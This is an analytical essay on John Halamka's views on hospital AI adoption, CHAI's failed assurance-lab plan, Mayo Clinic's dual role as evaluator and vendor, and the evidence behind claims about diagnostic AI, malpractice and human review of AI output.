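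Halamka thinks institutions that can test AI have "a societal responsibility" to help those that can't. Mayo's affiliates, about 50 around the world and mostly community hospitals, have asked it which tools to deploy. Mayo evaluates its own and other companies' products and recommends the ones it considers good enough.

This would spare small hospitals much duplicated work, and Mayo's judgement is probably better than a salesman's. But Halamka says the measures Mayo considers include positive predictive value, which will be lower at a hospital where the disease is rarer. The small hospital should first run the tool for a few weeks without showing clinicians the results, and count how many alerts are correct. It will also need somebody to watch for drift, because Mayo can't detect a change in another hospital's patients unless that hospital sends it results.

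In Halamka's plan, CHAI has the different role of defining "good enough". He compared this to malpractice, where the question is whether a doctor departed from the community's standard of care, and a bad outcome alone isn't enough. He wanted thousands of organisations to agree on a standard data card, model card and risk ranking so that each hospital wouldn't have to invent its own. He also said the public wanted driverless cars from Waymo to be 10,000 times better than a human driver, and somebody had to settle on a realistic standard.

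### The fight over assurance laboratories

In addition to writing standards, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in late 2023 that would test AI for hospitals before they bought it. Reader reported in March 2024 that Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, expected major universities to host the labs. Thirty health systems were preparing to open labs.

Start-ups and their investors objected that the universities were potential competitors. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several of the proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators, whose products might compete with the ones under review. Punit Soni, whose company Suki makes AI for doctors' paperwork, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies gain control of the rules for their industry. Yoo and Soni also had money at stake, but the conflict of interest they described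 was still real.

CHAI replied that smaller firms should join. Halamka promised sliding-scale membership fees to give them fair access to the labs, and Anderson said that small rural health systems could run labs too. Even with a lower fee, a start-up might have to send its product to a rival for evaluation.

The other objection was that a private group was taking over the government's work. Tripathi, then the federal coordinator for health IT, and an FDA official had non-voting seats on CHAI's board. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against outsourcing its responsibilities to CHAI. The AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), which thought federal AI rules would squeeze out smaller companies, complained in July of a "cozy relationship" between officials and CHAI. Both officials left the board that month. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that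 four Republican members of Congress asked Tripathi's agency later that year to withdraw its support for the labs.

When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who would pay for the tests and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

The plan for the labs collapsed in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals wanted more help monitoring the tools they already had than testing new ones. CHAI didn't announce the change until June, and Anderson now calls the labs a misstep.

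In October 2025, Makary and Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, accused CHAI of trying to act as a regulator. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they asked why the government would leave regulation to "the companies that profit from it". Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reported that O'Neill also said nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors for analysis. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called CHAI a "cartel".

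Anderson answered that CHAI brings people together to develop best practices and doesn't regulate anyone (OR Manager, 2025). He added that its members included start-ups and smaller providers (KFF Health News, *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*). O'Neill later said he had wanted to correct "the perception" that CHAI was a regulator (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*). Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the attack, though Anderson said no healthcare provider did.

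Anderson is right that CHAI has no legal power, but its standards could still gain legal force. Halamka's malpractice analogy depends on this, because a hospital that ignored an accepted standard would find it harder to defend itself in court. The members who write the standard would then help decide what counts as their own negligence, which is a reason to have patients, small companies and perhaps a regulator help write it.

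CHAI now concentrates on how hospitals manage AI. In May 2026 it published playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment and staff training, intended for hospitals of every size (CHAI, 2026). In October it added a playbook on the intake of AI tools. The playbooks also prepare hospitals for a voluntary certificate from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Commission launched the certificate in June, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)*.

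Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* explains that the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the individual products it uses. A hospital can therefore earn the certificate without knowing whether its sepsis algorithm works. Some product testing continues elsewhere. For instance, the American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab to test predictive AI for heart disease.

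### Mayo as judge and competitor

Mayo's service for its affiliates resembles a private assurance lab, and Yoo's objection applies to it too. The Platform approves other companies' products while selling its own chatbot, so a start-up with a rival chatbot that wants Mayo's approval has to ask a competitor for it. *Mayo's latest AI bet* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Mayo is also developing a large AI model with Microsoft, which the companies say should help with diagnosis and treatment planning.

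None of this shows that Mayo has treated a rival unfairly, and an institution with no stake in AI might not have the data or staff to test it. Federated testing could reduce the conflict of interest. Mayo could publish its pass marks in advance, have other hospitals test Mayo's products on their own records, and release every result, including failures. Until it does, an affiliate should ask which products Mayo rejected and whether any were Mayo's own.

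## How fast he would adopt AI, and for which tasks

Halamka doesn't think hospitals have much time to spare for testing AI. At the ViVE conference in February 2025, he said that people in most industrialised countries were living longer but spending the extra years sick, and that there wouldn't be enough caregivers to look after them. Southwick quotes him as concluding, "We have to use AI."

### The shortage of clinicians

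In May 2026 he gave KFF a longer version, which he credited to government leaders at Davos. He said people live into their 80s but stay healthy only into their 60s, so they need about 20 years of extra care, while birth rates in places like Japan and South Korea have fallen to 0.6 or 0.7 children per woman. Nursing and medical schools couldn't close the gap over the next 20 years without AI, he said. With AI, nurse practitioners could treat sicker patients, specialists could see the people who most need them, and more care could move to the home.

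The birth rate he cites is about right for South Korea but too low for Japan, where it is still above 1. It also matters less than he suggests to a hospital that is short of nurses today, because a child born this year won't finish nursing school until the late 2040s. That hospital could also raise pay, recruit abroad or press for fewer than 140 data items per visit.

The shortage is a good reason to want tools that save clinicians' time, but it doesn't show that any particular tool does. Halamka told KFF, without naming a study, that with AI-guided ultrasound, someone with a couple of hours' training can scan a heart as well as a technician with 30 years' experience. He thought this could help with six-week waits for an echocardiogram. If he is right, patients will get scans sooner, but somebody will still have to treat the extra people whose scans are abnormal.

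At ViVE he also asked whether a patient with no doctor in the area would rather have an imperfect algorithm or nothing. The answer depends on the kind of mistake the algorithm makes. If it wrongly classifies a man's chest pain as harmless, he might have been better off without it, because he might have driven to the nearest city instead.

### Start where mistakes are cheap

Halamka's motto for adoption is "Think big, start small, move fast", and he illustrates it with Mayo's programme for treating acutely ill patients at home. Mayo began with one patient in 2020 and studied every part of that patient's care. It went on to 10 patients, then 100, and had treated about 50,000 by February 2025. He said outcomes were the same or better and costs were lower. He stressed that Mayo sped up only after studying the effects.

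Starting small is sensible, but rare harms probably won't show up in a small pilot. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that no one in a 100-patient pilot will be seriously harmed by it. The hospital has to keep checking for harm as it expands the tool's use, which is why Halamka also wants surveillance after deployment.

Halamka decides what to adopt first by asking what happens when the tool is wrong. In AMA's *ChatGPT and AI integration in health care with John D. Halamka*, a 2023 interview, he said that a factual error in an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay was unlikely to hurt anyone, while an error in diagnosing a complex illness could do great harm. He had also asked ChatGPT for a press release, which was eloquent and "totally wrong", but he corrected the facts and finished in five minutes instead of an hour.

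He could correct it so quickly because he already knew the facts. A doctor who asks about a disease she has never seen is much less able to spot an error. The rule therefore needs a second question, about how easily the person checking the output will notice a mistake.

Ambient listening, software that drafts the medical note from a recorded conversation, does well on both questions. The doctor has just heard the conversation, and Halamka told the ViVE audience that the risk from an error was "pretty small". He said a system was already doing all the charting for hospital nurses in Arizona and Florida, without a keyboard. In 2026 he described this to KFF as a goal of Mayo's chief nursing officer, so the system may not have been doing all of it. He hoped to cut nurses' keyboard time from 50 percent of the day to 5 percent, which would free more than five hours of a 12-hour shift, less the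 time spent checking the drafts.

Halamka tried the software in a conversation with his mother. She said her husband had died 13 years ago, and the note described her as a widow, a word neither of them had used. The software's inference impressed him, but it would have been wrong if she had remarried. Most such errors are harmless, but a wrong dose or a missing allergy can mislead the next doctor, and developers may later train other algorithms on the same notes.

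Money also affects the order in which hospitals adopt AI tools. Halamka told KFF that a hospital with a great system that nobody pays for will just "go bankrupt quicker", and he suggested that payment rules discourage hospitals from giving chemotherapy at home. A hospital may therefore start with the tool that brings in the most revenue, regardless of its risk.

### Why generative AI comes later

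In 2023 Halamka said that generative AI was not yet transparent, consistent or reliable, as Siwicki reported in *Generative AI 'not reliable yet,' says Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*. He asked how anyone could assess its accuracy when its answers vary from one use to the next.

The variation in answers is a smaller problem than he suggests. A tester can ask the same question 100 times and count the wrong answers, and a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be no safer. Deciding what counts as wrong is harder. A prediction of heart failure is one claim with one outcome, but a page of advice may contain 20 claims, some of them matters of judgement, and an expert has to grade them all.

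Predictive AI is not always the safer choice either. At ViVE, Halamka called predictive tools that suggest a diagnosis "fairly low risk", but the sepsis alert that Adam Hart resisted in Nevada was also predictive.

His position has moved gradually. In 2023 he was happy for generative AI to draft emails and letters for a person to edit, and Mayo was already using it for messages. But he said it was "not quite ready yet" for differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. That October he said Mayo was limiting the risk by training models only on its own de-identified data and checking how well algorithms worked for different groups of patients, according to MedCity News' *How Mayo Clinic Is Approaching Generative AI Risk Mitigation* (2023). In February 2025 he said that all generative AI hallucinated, whatever its makers claimed. healthsystemCIO's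 *Mayo’s Halamka Advises Matching Degree of AI Autonomy to Workflow Risk Profile* (2025) reports that by October he was advising organizations to match an AI's autonomy to the risk of the task.

### A score for every answer

In May 2026 Halamka told KFF that people trust a chatbot's answer because it is fast and well phrased, even when it is false and a more accurate product exists. His "dream" was an accuracy score on every answer. The National Library of Medicine and private companies might build a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the links between them, and software would check each answer against it. A patient who asked Claude about her medical record would see a confidence score of, say, 0.9 or 0.1.

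Such a system could catch some errors well, such as an impossible dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, by breaking an answer into separate claims and looking up each one. Combining the results into one score is harder. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The developers would also have to show that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, which means having doctors grade thousands of them.

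Other errors would get through because the facts are right in general but the advice is wrong for the particular patient. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, so an answer recommending them for Hart's patient might have scored well even though she had a dialysis catheter.

Omissions are another difficulty. Halamka and Cerrato describe a relative of Halamka's who was considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean, with the baby in a breech position. Halamka compared similar past cases and found five times the usual risk of death or serious harm to the baby. A chatbot told her that American doctors lacked training in breech delivery, and that the right doctor would greatly reduce the risk. She found one, and her uterus ruptured. She and the baby survived, but she needed a huge blood transfusion. One bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad, but rupture is a known danger of labour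 after a caesarean, and a doctor's skill with breech babies does little to prevent it. A fact-checker could have approved the chatbot's statement about training without noticing that it left out the risk of rupture.

The medical literature can also be wrong. Halamka told KFF that a colleague at the National Library of Medicine had estimated that 60 percent of what he learned in medical school in the 1980s was wrong. A knowledge graph from 1985 would have given much of it a high score. A warning beside each doubtful claim would be more useful and easier to build than a single score for the whole answer.

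### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026 *Science* published a study that bears on Halamka's view that generative AI wasn't ready for diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of medical experts, as Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. It requests information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. Doctors worked through the same kind of exercise.

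EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

The new study answers one objection to Microsoft's earlier test. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised that test because its 21 doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the new study, references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, but they were still 47 points behind the AI. The doctors were generalists working alone, though, and a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists.

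Most of the system's diagnostic ability seems to come from the underlying model. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint on the earlier version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent alone and 85.5 percent as part of Microsoft's system. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore retest it whenever the vendor changes the model.

"Not quite ready" was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer describes what generative AI can do with a written case. Ordinary care adds difficulties, because a frightened patient may leave things out and a doctor may ignore good advice. The study didn't measure patients' outcomes, so the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, Halamka's old hospital, to compare the system's assessments of real patients with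 those of doctors working independently.

### Mayo's own chatbot

Mayo Clinic Platform launched its clinical decision tool in November 2026 without waiting for that study, and the tool combines a patient's information with the relevant evidence, according to Vaidya and Hughes. Pennic reports that Mayo updates the tool's chatbot daily with trial results, guidelines and drug warnings, and that doctors can operate the risk calculators by voice.

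In some ways the tool fits Halamka's earlier caution. Its answers cite medical literature that a doctor can check, and Gelareh Zadeh, the Platform's chief medical officer, said it "does not replace clinical judgment". But he told the AMA in 2023 that using ChatGPT to diagnose complex conditions had a high potential for harm, and Mayo now sells a chatbot to help diagnose such conditions.

Generative AI has improved enough to justify a change of mind. But a hospital still needs to know how often this chatbot is wrong, and there don't seem to be any public accuracy figures for it. Pennic says Mayo's researchers validated the Mayo-developed calculators, but that doesn't show how accurate the chatbot is. Citations are a weaker safeguard than the score Halamka wanted six months earlier, because a busy doctor has to open the paper to check whether it supports the answer. By his own rules, Mayo should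 publish error rates for each specialty and keep testing as the daily updates arrive.

### Will doctors be negligent if they don't use AI?

At ViVE, Sonia Singh of the consultancy AVIA asked Halamka whether failing to use AI could one day count as malpractice. "Absolutely," he said. He expected AI to become part of the standard of care in "just a few years". His example was a Mayo algorithm that he said detects pancreatic cancer at "stage zero", on average two years before any radiologist can see it.

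In 2023 he had made a more modest claim, that algorithms could find the cancer on old scans two years before it became clinically apparent. That compares when an algorithm could detect the cancer with when patients were diagnosed. It doesn't show that no radiologist could have seen the tumour on the same scan. To show that, researchers would have to give the old scans to radiologists who didn't know which patients later became ill.

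Finding a cancer two years earlier also doesn't mean the patient will live two years longer. A patient might learn of her cancer in 2028 and die in 2029. If an algorithm had found it in 2026 and treatment hadn't helped, she would still have died in 2029, but her survival after diagnosis would have been three years instead of one. Doctors call this lead-time bias. A trial can avoid it by comparing deaths among patients whose scans the algorithm reads with deaths among similar patients whose scans it doesn't.

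False alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose 50 of 100,000 people have a hidden pancreatic tumour, and an algorithm detects 90 percent of the tumours and clears 90 percent of healthy people. It would find 45 cancers and raise 9,995 false alarms. If no human can see the tumours, a radiologist can't dismiss the false alarms by looking at the scans again. In 2023 Halamka asked whether hospitals would have an ethical duty to rerun approved algorithms on thousands of old scans that doctors had read as normal. At the rates in this example, doing so could frighten about 220 healthy people for each cancer found.

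His colonoscopy figures are also poorly supported. In 2023 he said that experts missed about 15 percent of small polyps and a machine missed 3 percent. The same year he told the AMA that people missed 20 percent of lesions and the algorithm missed 3 percent. He didn't name a study or give the number of false alarms in either case.

Still, polyp detection supports his malpractice prediction better than pancreatic cancer detection does. When the software highlights a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at it immediately, so a false alarm wastes only seconds. But finding more polyps doesn't necessarily help patients, because many small ones never become cancer and removing them carries some risk.

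The prediction is less than two years old, so it is too early to call it wrong. American courts usually rely on expert witnesses in malpractice cases, and those witnesses often cite professional guidelines. The prediction will look much stronger once a major medical society tells doctors to use AI for a particular test and a court holds a doctor liable for not using it.

### Can a human nearby catch the mistakes?

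Doctors can also get into trouble for disagreeing with AI. Halamka told KFF that in Dublin, heads of radiology from around the world said to him that they hated AI. Even if 95 percent of an AI's positive findings were right, they said, documenting their disagreement with the other 5 percent would take more time than the correct findings saved.

That means 95 correct findings and five disagreements out of every 100. If each correct finding saves one minute, each disagreement would have to take 19 minutes to cancel out the benefit. Less time would be enough if the radiologist had already seen some of the fractures, because those correct findings save nothing.

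Halamka blames a culture that allows AI no margin of error, though human doctors make many errors. He said that if his own AUC were 0.6 and an algorithm's were 0.8, most people should prefer the algorithm. He is right to compare AI with real doctors, but there is good reason to require it to be more than slightly better, since a flaw in a popular algorithm can affect every hospital that uses it, while one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients.

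The radiologists' complaint also points to a weakness in his main safeguard, a "human nearby" who checks the AI's work. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes 20 minutes, tired doctors will agree more often than they should. This would get worse if his malpractice prediction came true, because a doctor who wrongly overruled the AI would have to defend her decision in court.

People may defer to a machine even without such pressure. In August 2025 the column *The Emperor's New Clothes* asked whether chatbots were making clinicians lazy or overconfident. Mediformatica lists it under "Digital Health Frontier", which is also the name of the Platform's own series. Hart's charge nurse trusted a bad alert, but one incident doesn't show how often this happens. A hospital could find out by planting known errors in a sample of AI drafts and counting how many its staff catch, then correcting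 the rest before they reach a patient's record.

Careful checking also uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a note and four to check a draft properly, the software saves her six. She can save nine and a half by skimming the draft for 30 seconds, but then her review offers little protection against errors. The trade-off is worst in places with few clinicians, where Halamka thinks the need for AI is greatest.

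He wants medical schools to teach students to judge AI tools instead of memorising facts. He told KFF they weren't doing this, and that he didn't want the next generation of doctors to accept AI's advice blindly. Such training would help, but students still need to memorise a good deal. Hart, for example, knew what a dialysis catheter meant for a patient about to receive fluids. Without that knowledge, he might not have thought to look it up.

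Human review is weakest for AI agents, which act instead of just giving advice. A nurse can correct a draft note before signing it, but an agent could cancel a thousand prescriptions in a few seconds, before anyone could review them. Security chiefs at large cloud companies have told Halamka that an attacker who took over a company's agents could shut the company down within seconds. He criticised OpenClaw, free software that can run a person's email, shopping and door locks, for having "no security of any kind". A hospital can limit the damage an agent can do by letting it prepare an order but not place it, and by giving it access only to the records it needs for the task.
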